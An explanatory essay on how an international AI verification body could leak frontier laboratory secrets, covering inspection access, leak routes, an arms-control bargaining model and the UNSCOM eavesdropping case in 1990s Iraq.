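# Preventing an International AI Monitoring Body from Becoming a Route to Frontier Laboratory Technology

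## What a monitoring body would see inside an AI laboratory

An international AI monitoring body is a proposed organisation that would check whether states and companies comply with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement might limit the size of new models, require safety tests before release, or ban some research. Writers often compare the body with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. No international organisation appears to have the power to inspect the laboratories that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, so accounts of what inspectors would do there are based on proposals and on precedents from other fields.

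The body would need access to the places where companies train and run their most valuable models. The states that fund and staff it would include competitors in AI. One of them could use the inspections to obtain technology that it would otherwise have to develop or steal.

Technical papers on the problem borrow two terms from computer security. The prover must show compliance, and the verifier demands and checks the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows the prover to be a private institution or a government, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. In plainer terms, the prover is the inspected party, the state or company whose facility the inspectors check. The verifier may be the monitoring body itself or a rival state acting through it, and the inspected party may be unable to tell which. Collateral information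 is anything an inspection reveals beyond whether the inspected party is complying. For example, an inspector who comes to count chips may also notice how the engineers have wired them together.

### How developers train and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. Software measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. No single chip could finish the job, so thousands of specialised AI chips share it for months and exchange their corrections over a fast network.

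A second phase, post-training, turns this text predictor into something useful. People rate the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. Developers also have the model reason at length through mathematics or programming problems, and then they reinforce the reasoning that works. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described these reasoning models as systems that train on their own thoughts. To run the finished model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in users' requests. The weights no longer change, and a single copy needs far fewer chips than training did.

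A thief could want either the weights or the training know-how behind them. RAND, an American research organisation, defined weights in 2024 as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file. Nobody can memorise that, but a pocket-sized drive can hold it. Sending it out over a network takes time and leaves traces. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can use the model at once, or adapt it, without doing any research.

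Training know-how covers the algorithms, settings, data choices and engineering practice that produce a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a visible screen. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Other know-how takes the form of training software tens of thousands of lines long, but size is a poor guide to importance. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held thought that someone could have picked up the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by overhearing a phone call.

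The same researchers estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a laboratory one year behind in its methods needs about three times the computing for the same result. A stolen method also stays useful longer than stolen weights, because its new owner can apply it to every later model, while the weights lose value as better models appear. Nobody can make a person forget a method, and once engineers have built it into their own systems, an outsider will struggle to prove where it came from.

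Know-how, however, is of little use to a state without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The states that could use it best are therefore those with strong laboratories of their own, and an agreement on frontier AI could hardly exclude them. Know-how and weights also overlap somewhat, since weights reveal some of the methods used to train them.

### Five questions and the access each needs

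How much an inspection exposes depends on the question it has to answer.

| Monitoring question | Access the verifier needs | What that access can expose |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips exist, and where? | Entry to data centres and chip factories; serial numbers; cameras | Locations, total computing capacity, layout of the site |
| Is a large training run under way? | Power readings, activity logs or network traffic; sometimes samples of the work to repeat | Size and timing of the next model; in the deeper checks, code, data and weights |
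| Which model is running? | A fingerprint of the weights in use, or signed records from the chips | Existence and scale of unreleased models; the weights, if the check handles the file itself |
| Did the model pass its safety tests? | A way to run tests on the model, and proof that it is the one in use | Detailed capabilities and weaknesses; possibly the weights |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Code, experiment records, research plans, interviews, resident auditors | Training know-how |

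Counting chips is the least intrusive form of monitoring. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe inspectors who compare the identifiers on chips with a declared inventory and visit the factories to estimate output. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such visits could begin immediately, whereas chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. Finding undeclared chips is harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats it as one of the problem's three tasks. Baker and colleagues judge that a list of who owns which chips helps a competitor much less than a record of what the chips do. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other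 where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger.

To detect a training run, a verifier first multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity in use, and the duration of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The verifier compares this total with the agreed limit, but a rival can also use it to estimate how large the company's next model will be.

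The total alone does not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Power readings give hints, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would be enough against a state trying to deceive. More certainty requires more access. A verifier might read the code for a time, or rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's network traffic as evidence that no undeclared work took place. Scher and Thiergart also describe restricting the connections between groups of chips so that users' text can pass but the far larger training corrections cannot. This needs no access to code, but inspectors would still need to enter the building and monitor the cables.

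To establish which model is running, a verifier has to match the weights on the chips with a model the company has declared. Even a check that never displays the weights can reveal how many models the company has and how heavily it uses each. This matters because developers keep strong models to themselves for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition long before its planned release. A competitor that learns such a model exists also learns that the approach works, and can avoid spending money on approaches that do not.

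Both the developer and the verifier have secrets to protect during a safety test. According to Scher and Thiergart, the verifier must test the right model, neither party may steal from the other during the test, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. A rival with a full set of results on hacking or weapons design, for example, would learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. The developer could prepare the model to pass if it saw the questions in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a pass or a fail, which leaves little opportunity to extract other information.

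Verifying a ban on research conflicts most directly with protecting a laboratory's technology, because an inspector cannot judge whether a training method is new without learning what it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such restrictions, including resident auditors, interviews, monitoring software on employees' devices and review of research plans. Counting chips would not be an adequate substitute. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models had needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide.

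Scher would prefer an AI system to read the code and report only findings relevant to compliance. He concedes that inspectors would then have to confirm that the right review happens every time and that nobody can fool the AI. His catalogue also includes measures to stop AI methods from spreading, but monitoring would undermine that aim if its staff passed those methods on.

### Four routes from an inspection to a rival

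Suppose a company in Country A declares a data centre with 60,000 AI chips and says it uses the site only to run models for users, not to train them. The monitoring body sends five inspectors for three days. One of them comes from Country B, which has its own laboratories and wants to catch up.

Suppose an inspector from Country B also works for its intelligence service. An escort stays with him throughout, a practice that Baker and colleagues recommend based on decades of nuclear arms control, and would stop him if he tried to plug in a drive. But in the control room he reads the settings on an engineer's screen, and over lunch he asks another engineer why the company divides its model among the chips in such an unusual way. That evening he writes down what he learned. He can't take the model's weights this way, because he can't memorize them, but he has taken know-how without setting off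 an alarm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include glimpsing a screen and asking a friendly question among 44 methods of attack, and the experts at their workshop ranked human spying as the most serious category.

Monitoring equipment could carry a model's weights out of the laboratory. The team installs network taps, which copy data as it passes along a cable, and power meters. If Country B's agents had altered the taps at the factory, each one could also store data outside the agreed sample for a maintenance technician to collect later, without the other inspectors knowing. The weights cross the network when operators load the model from storage onto the chips, so a tap in the right place could record all of them. A power meter on the same rack would capture far less. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They add that taps are useful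 only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key, so even legitimate monitoring might require the company to leave traffic unencrypted or share its key.

The inspectors keep serial numbers, site plans, activity logs and interview notes at their headquarters. Hackers from Country B could break into this archive without going near the data centre. The archive also holds files on every other company the body has inspected, which makes it a more attractive target than any one company's site. The damage from a breach would depend on what the body chose to keep. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a full declaration of how a company uses its chips would include model weights, training data and code, so they want the checking to happen inside protected systems that release little more than a verdict.

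The last route does not require anyone to break a rule. For example, the monitoring body might accurately report to every member state that a laboratory has 60,000 chips, that nearly all of them are busy, and that inspectors found no training. Analysts in Country B estimate from public figures that the company's products need about 35,000 chips, so the other 25,000 are probably serving a model that the company has not announced. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal other strategic information. Punishing leaks would not help, since nobody leaked anything. A vaguer report would help, but it would also reassure the other members less.

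### The inspected party's reasons to exaggerate

The company in Country A could cite all four dangers as grounds for keeping the inspectors out. A company hiding a training run would cite them too. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A company that is cheating therefore needs a respectable excuse, and protecting secrets is the obvious one. Wasil and colleagues list concealing code and intellectual property among the ways to evade an inspection. Honest companies may also overstate the dangers, because inspections take time and money. Country B has the opposite interest and will play the dangers down.

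The alternatives an inspected company would accept are a better guide to its concerns than either side's warnings. If it is worried about revealing the settings on a screen, it can switch the screen off before the inspectors come in. If it distrusts the taps, it can ask to take a random sample of them apart, as Baker and colleagues propose. Wasil and colleagues envisage access just wide enough to rule out an unauthorised training run, without showing exactly what tasks the chips perform. A company that names a particular secret and offers another way to answer the inspectors' question is more believable than one that refuses entry to the whole building, although a careful cheat might offer an alternative because it knows how to defeat it.

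## Why inspection that reassures one state exposes another

A state that is keeping an agreement may still have good reason to refuse inspectors, because the access that would prove its compliance could also show a rival how to beat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this transparency–security trade-off to explain why rivals seldom negotiate arms limits, even though arms races are expensive and negotiation could often produce the same balance of power. They point out that inspectors with enough access would catch any cheating, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, must also account for why states refuse that access.

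### The conditions for a deal

The mathematical model has two states: A, which monitors, and B, which may arm. In each period they divide something worth 1. Each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so all periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ). A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as going to war or starting an arms race. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success improves B's bargaining position from then on. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent of arming would be a secret training run above the agreed limit.

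A cannot see the investment itself. It receives a signal that reveals an investment with probability τ<sub>c</sub> if B is closed and A has to rely on satellites and spies. The probability rises to τ<sub>o</sub> if B is open to inspectors. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make a deal harder to sustain.

Openness also affects how the two states would fare in a conflict. W<sub>c</sub><sup>A</sup> is A's expected outcome from a conflict if B has stayed closed, and W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> is A's expected outcome if B has been open. W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> may be higher because inspectors may have learned something useful, and B's prospects may be correspondingly worse. W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> is B's expected outcome once it has armed.

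A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman call one the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ<sub>o</sub>(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>)

The right-hand side is B's gain from cheating, where V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> is what B would get if A punished it. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both states from racing. The term in square brackets is the probability that A discovers the cheating, either because B succeeds in arming or because A detects a failed attempt. B has no incentive to cheat if it risks losing more than it could gain.

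The other is the security requirement:

1 + δW<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. A could exploit what its inspectors have learned. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm. If that attempt failed, B would get V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>, its value without a deal. When the sum exceeds the total value the states have to share, no division can keep both of them in the deal.

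The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum for τ<sub>o</sub>, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If A learned nothing from inspections that would help it in a conflict, some deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however great the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect each other. A severe enough trade-off for either state then rules out a deal.

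### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, δ is 0.9, so the total value is 10. A secret programme costs B 0.18 per period and has a 0.1 chance of success. Without a deal, the two states race. A can then expect 6.5 and B can expect 3, so the race wastes 0.5 of the total. If B's programme succeeded, B could expect 8.

Cheating is then worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.27 to B. If monitoring leaked nothing, A would need to detect cheating with a probability of at least 0.56. Suppose satellites and spies detect it with a probability of only 0.2, so A needs inspectors. Suppose also that each further 0.1 of detection probability leaks secrets that shift 0.1 of value from B to A in a race.

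With these numbers, the security requirement caps the total leak at 0.2, which limits detection to 0.4. But the transparency requirement has risen to 0.66, because a stronger A demands a larger share and leaves less to reward B for complying, so no level of openness satisfies both states.

| Arrangement | Detection | Value leaked | Does it deter cheating? | Is it safe for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
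| Inspectors with limited access | 0.4 | 0.2 | No (0.21 is less than 0.29) | Just (10.00 out of 10) |
| Inspectors with wide access | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes (0.33 exceeds 0.32) | No (10.27 out of 10) |
| Instrument that leaks a quarter as much | 0.7 | 0.125 | Yes (0.33 exceeds 0.28) | Yes (9.93 out of 10) |

With the instrument, any detection probability of 0.58 or higher would support a deal. Even an instrument that only halved the leak would be just enough, at a detection probability of 0.6, but any smaller reduction would leave the two states racing.

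In the model, both states know all these values, but real governments have to guess them and can guess badly. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors mainly to protect Saddam Hussein's regime from overthrow, while senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

### Evidence from past arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, including Iraq and the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but could not agree on armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. The Allies had already shown in Germany that such inspections could work,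 but Britain refused them at home because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

The closest parallel to the instrument in the example comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, as part of a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American policymakers later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. In the second round of talks they proposed entry to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. They understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.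 Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had been protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This indicates the size of the races, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence is also uneven, because internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than British and American ones. Uppsala University (2026) found that verification in past arms control only partly increased with the danger of the weapon. One would expect this from the theory, since a more dangerous weapon makes states want more inspection but may also make inspection riskier to accept.

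### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets the monitoring might expose.

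| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. The groups are small, and other causes could explain individual failures, but nuclear technology offers a useful contrast. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet states accepted inspectors there, partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals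 little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They have in mind military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would instead examine data centres. Like a battleship, a large data centre is big, slow to build and hard to disguise, so counting its chips belongs in the same category as inspecting warships, where restricted inspections have worked. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder and does fall in the dead zone, because the same chips can train a banned model or serve permitted users, and can do either for a company or an army.

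A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but by the early 1970s they could limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. Military missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites. Data centres could change similarly. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between chips, which would make data centres that serve users physically different from those that train models. Keeping military work out of inspected buildings would put fewer secrets at risk. Both measures would cost money and reduce flexibility.

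Other writers disagree about how far arms control can serve as a guide. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to levels that nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation includes developing an affordable, secure way to check hardware while preserving privacy, so this conclusion also depends on reducing what inspections leak.

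### When better monitoring is better spying

New technology lets inspectors see more, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether it helps states reach agreements depends on how a state uses it. Better satellites make agreements easier, because a rival would take the pictures anyway and the agreement exposes nothing new. For tools that need the inspected state's permission, the effect depends on whether that state can limit what the tool collects and confirm that the limit holds, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control.

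A human inspector offers only some of this control. The host can choose the route and the length of the visit, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around and can't find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on its direction and resolution.

Vaynman rates AI analysis poorly because the inspected state can no longer tell which details are dangerous to reveal when software might combine them with information from elsewhere. The monitoring state could explain what its software can do, but that would reveal its own AI methods. If the two states are rivals in AI, those methods may be among the secrets the agreement is supposed to protect.

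Vaynman also doubted in 2021 that AI was reliable enough for monitoring, citing image classifiers that a few stickers could fool. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes them better monitors but also better at inferring what the inspected state wants to keep secret. She suspected that states might stick to cameras and human inspectors because they understand how these could be used to spy. Those methods suit a missile factory better than an AI laboratory, where an inspector can memorise a valuable training method. Her suggestion that rivals develop monitoring tools together looks more useful for AI laboratories, because each state could then see for itself what the tool can do.

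### Does secrecy feed suspicion?

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these problems reinforce one another. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a set amount of computation. Fear of spying leads each to restrict what it shares. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis catches more violations, but it also extracts more information from each piece of data, so a stronger monitor can make agreement less likely.

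History clearly supports the claim that fear of spying leads states to restrict access, as Britain did between the wars and both superpowers did in the missile talks. It is less clear that the resulting doubt leads to ever greater demands. This happened in Iraq, where the United States kept asking for more transparency and Iraq kept resisting. In the missile talks, however, American negotiators asked for less access than before and accepted that some cheating might go undetected. Daley's own example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number had a scientific basis, and the two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The cycle he describes is a real danger, but negotiators have escaped it by changing the method of inspection,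 tolerating some doubt or narrowing the agreement.

In the worked example, a small change could be enough to lose a deal. If the instrument leaked 40 per cent as much as the inspectors, both states would accept detection probabilities between 0.59 and 0.70. The deal would fail if a legislature insisted on 0.8, or if better analysis pushed the leak above 50 per cent. There may also be obstacles other than spying. As Daley acknowledges, a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

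To slow the cycle, he proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this requirement. Filterability extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single tool to the whole arrangement. A monitoring body would have to specify which attackers it was guarding against, test what they could learn by combining many answers with outside information, and limit how long it kept records.

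Daley admits that nobody has shown this to be possible against a state. He cites experiments that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a state could attack the whole system and combine its outputs with satellite images, power data and recruitment notices. He expects some leakage to remain under any design.

### What would break the link

A neutral monitoring body is an attempt to escape the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state is complying. Both states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep the other's spies out. States have seldom used third parties in bilateral agreements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In multilateral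 agreements, bodies set up by the treaty or existing outside it handled verification 47 per cent of the time.

The optimistic reply to Daley is that technology can replace much of this trust. If remote monitoring alone makes cheating unattractive, the inspected state does not have to open its facilities. In the worked example, this would require satellites and spies to raise their detection rate from 0.2 to 0.56. They might do that for large undeclared buildings, but satellite images do not show what the chips inside a building are computing.

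An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes cryptographic methods that address that gap. They would let a state run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct, while showing its rival only the result. For these methods to work in an AI agreement, the data would have to be genuine and complete, because even a perfect proof about declared chips would not detect a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part.

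The equipment producing the records would have to withstand a determined government. Existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The proofs would also have to be practical at the scale of a data centre. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes ideal checks as taking far less work than repeating the computation and revealing nothing about the private data. For now, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours examining evidence in isolated rooms, with such proofs as a second option "if and when they mature". Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that an AI reviewer that reports only its findings was one to four years away, and warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy.

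Even flawless cryptography would protect only what the agreement allows a state to keep secret. A rival could still draw conclusions from an honest report, as Country B's analysts did from the chip count.

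## How United States intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq

The best-documented case of a government using an international inspectorate to spy comes from Iraq in the 1990s. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take photographs and samples, question staff and install cameras. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls these the most intrusive inspection powers any international body had ever used in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

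From 1996, American intelligence agencies used UNSCOM's presence to listen to Iraqi communications in two ways, one that UNSCOM's leaders had approved and another that, according to a later newspaper investigation, they knew nothing about.

### Why UNSCOM depended on governments

The Security Council had expected Iraq to declare its weapons and the inspectors to check the list. Iraq's declarations were false, so the inspectors had to search a large country, which required intelligence. The UN had no spy planes and no analysts to read aerial photographs. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to help build an intelligence unit. In *What UNSCOM Achieved*, an interview for the American television series Frontline, he explained that people trained to read such photographs work for governments, usually in intelligence.

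Governments also paid most of UNSCOM's staff. Weapons experts came for a few weeks at a time, often from national defence laboratories. Germany provided aircraft, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane. Hatt, a British defence official who was one of UNSCOM's commissioners, recalls in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001) that it was constantly short of money and more than once had to beg governments for it.

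UNSCOM told its inspectors to take no instructions from any government, but Tucker thought that national interests still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. As a condition of using the U-2, UNSCOM told the US government before each flight which places it wanted photographed, so American officials could see which sites the inspectors suspected.

Ritter tried to reduce this dependence by taking the U-2 film to Israeli analysts, with American permission. He says Israeli help kept the inspections going in 1995. But Israel, which had its own interests in Iraq, gained access to American aerial photographs of the country, and some American officials resented losing control of the information.

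### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

By 1995 inspectors were repeatedly finding suspected weapons sites empty. That August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and revealed how much they had missed. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, then approved a more aggressive method called "Shake the Tree". Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) reports that inspectors arrived unannounced to provoke a reaction. A U-2 photographed any suspicious movements, while inspectors on the ground recorded the radio traffic of the Iraqis hiding the weapons.

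*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 the inspectors recorded radio traffic with commercial scanners, and that the recordings were carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The recordings served UNSCOM's mandate, but they were also useful to the United States, which wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, because the Iraqi units that moved the weapons also guarded him.

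Two American newspapers exposed the operation on 6 January 1999, and US officials soon confirmed it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the officials said they had given UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, and they blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader. UNSCOM had authorised the collection but did not control what happened to the results. The Irish Times' *UNSCOM colluded with US* reports that Ekeus had complained about American intelligence agencies in a memo to the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in September 1996, eight months after the eavesdropping began.

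In June 1996, Iraq had good reason to suspect that UNSCOM inspectors were helping a coup, even if they did only what UNSCOM asked. Ritter says that nine CIA covert operatives served on a team that inspected sites belonging to the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam. At the time, the United States was backing a coup that relied on units of that force. Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot, and an Iraqi told Ritter that the inspectors were serving it. Ritter says the nine did UNSCOM's work, and he has no direct evidence that they also helped the plotters.

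### The antennas in the camera relays

The Washington Post revealed the unauthorised channel on 2 March 1999. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment inside UNSCOM's monitoring system, which covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to the sites to collect tapes from the system's cameras. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

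The United States supplied the technicians who built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman's sources, these technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, which makes them hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites. The operatives therefore placed some relays near important points in the Iraqi army's network.

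| | Radio scanners | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Security forces hiding weapons | Ordinary army communications |
| UNSCOM's leadership | Approved the operation | Chairmen denied knowing of it |
| Value to inspectors | Showed how Iraq hid weapons | Almost none |
| US government response | Confirmed it in January 1999 | Declined to confirm or deny it |

An American official told Gellman that the agencies wanted their own access because they could not count on a multinational body to keep operating. Officials had considered the damage that exposure would do to arms control, but they went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely.

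Gellman relied on anonymous US government employees and on documents describing the operation, and he did not report that anyone had recovered an antenna. He wrote that UNSCOM technicians had noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission as U-2s passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in that city. Britain intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency to explain, but got no answer. These details fit Gellman's account, but they became public through the same article.

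In January a senior American official said that everyone the United States placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. When Gellman asked again for the March article, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. Ekeus at first told him, "I think it can't be true", reasoning that Iraqi counter-intelligence was always taking the relay stations apart and would have found anything odd. In late April he told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown a "fatal lack of judgment". Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded him in 1997, said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened. The operation probably took place, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the radio scanners, which the government admitted.

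UNSCOM had some warning. Its director of operations, an American colonel named James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relays because the engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman's sources said the CIA informed Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

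Ritter would neither confirm nor deny Gellman's account, but he said he had once come across what looked like unauthorised American spying. He told Duelfer of his suspicions, and Duelfer advised him to stop investigating or risk trouble with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Ritter gave Duelfer a written memo but did not go to Ekeus, explaining later that he was "American, above all else". If his account is right, the warning never reached the chairman because both men put national secrecy first.

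### Where Ritter and Butler disagree

Ritter resigned in August 1998, saying that the Security Council and the United States were failing to enforce Iraq's disarmament. He made broader accusations after news leaked that the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel. He said that by the end the United States had taken over the eavesdropping, and UNSCOM no longer knew what was being collected or how much. He also accused Butler of letting Washington decide which inspections went ahead.

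Butler told Frontline that he had refused some of Ritter's plans because they would not have worked and would have harmed UNSCOM politically. He acknowledged that the United States had raised concerns about Ritter, but said that others had too. The American decision to keep part of the intercepts supports Ritter's complaint about control. But the CIA had cut off Ritter's access to the electronic surveillance before he resigned, so he could not have seen everything the surveillance later collected.

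Ritter and Butler also disagree about whether the United States used information from Ritter's inspections to choose some of its targets when it and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. Ritter believes it did. He cites a barracks in Tikrit that he says nobody knew about before his team found it, where the bombs hit the places the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Butler doubted that the Pentagon would rely on any single source for targeting, and he did not think Ritter could know how the targets were chosen. The accuracy of the bombs shows that the Americans knew the layout, but not how they learned it. Butler had no direct knowledge of the targeting either, and both men had reputations to defend.

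### Iraq's spying on the inspectors

Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio traffic. They also placed spies inside UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. Tucker recounts that when Hussein Kamel met UNSCOM's chairman, Ekeus, after defecting, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents and refused to speak in front of him.

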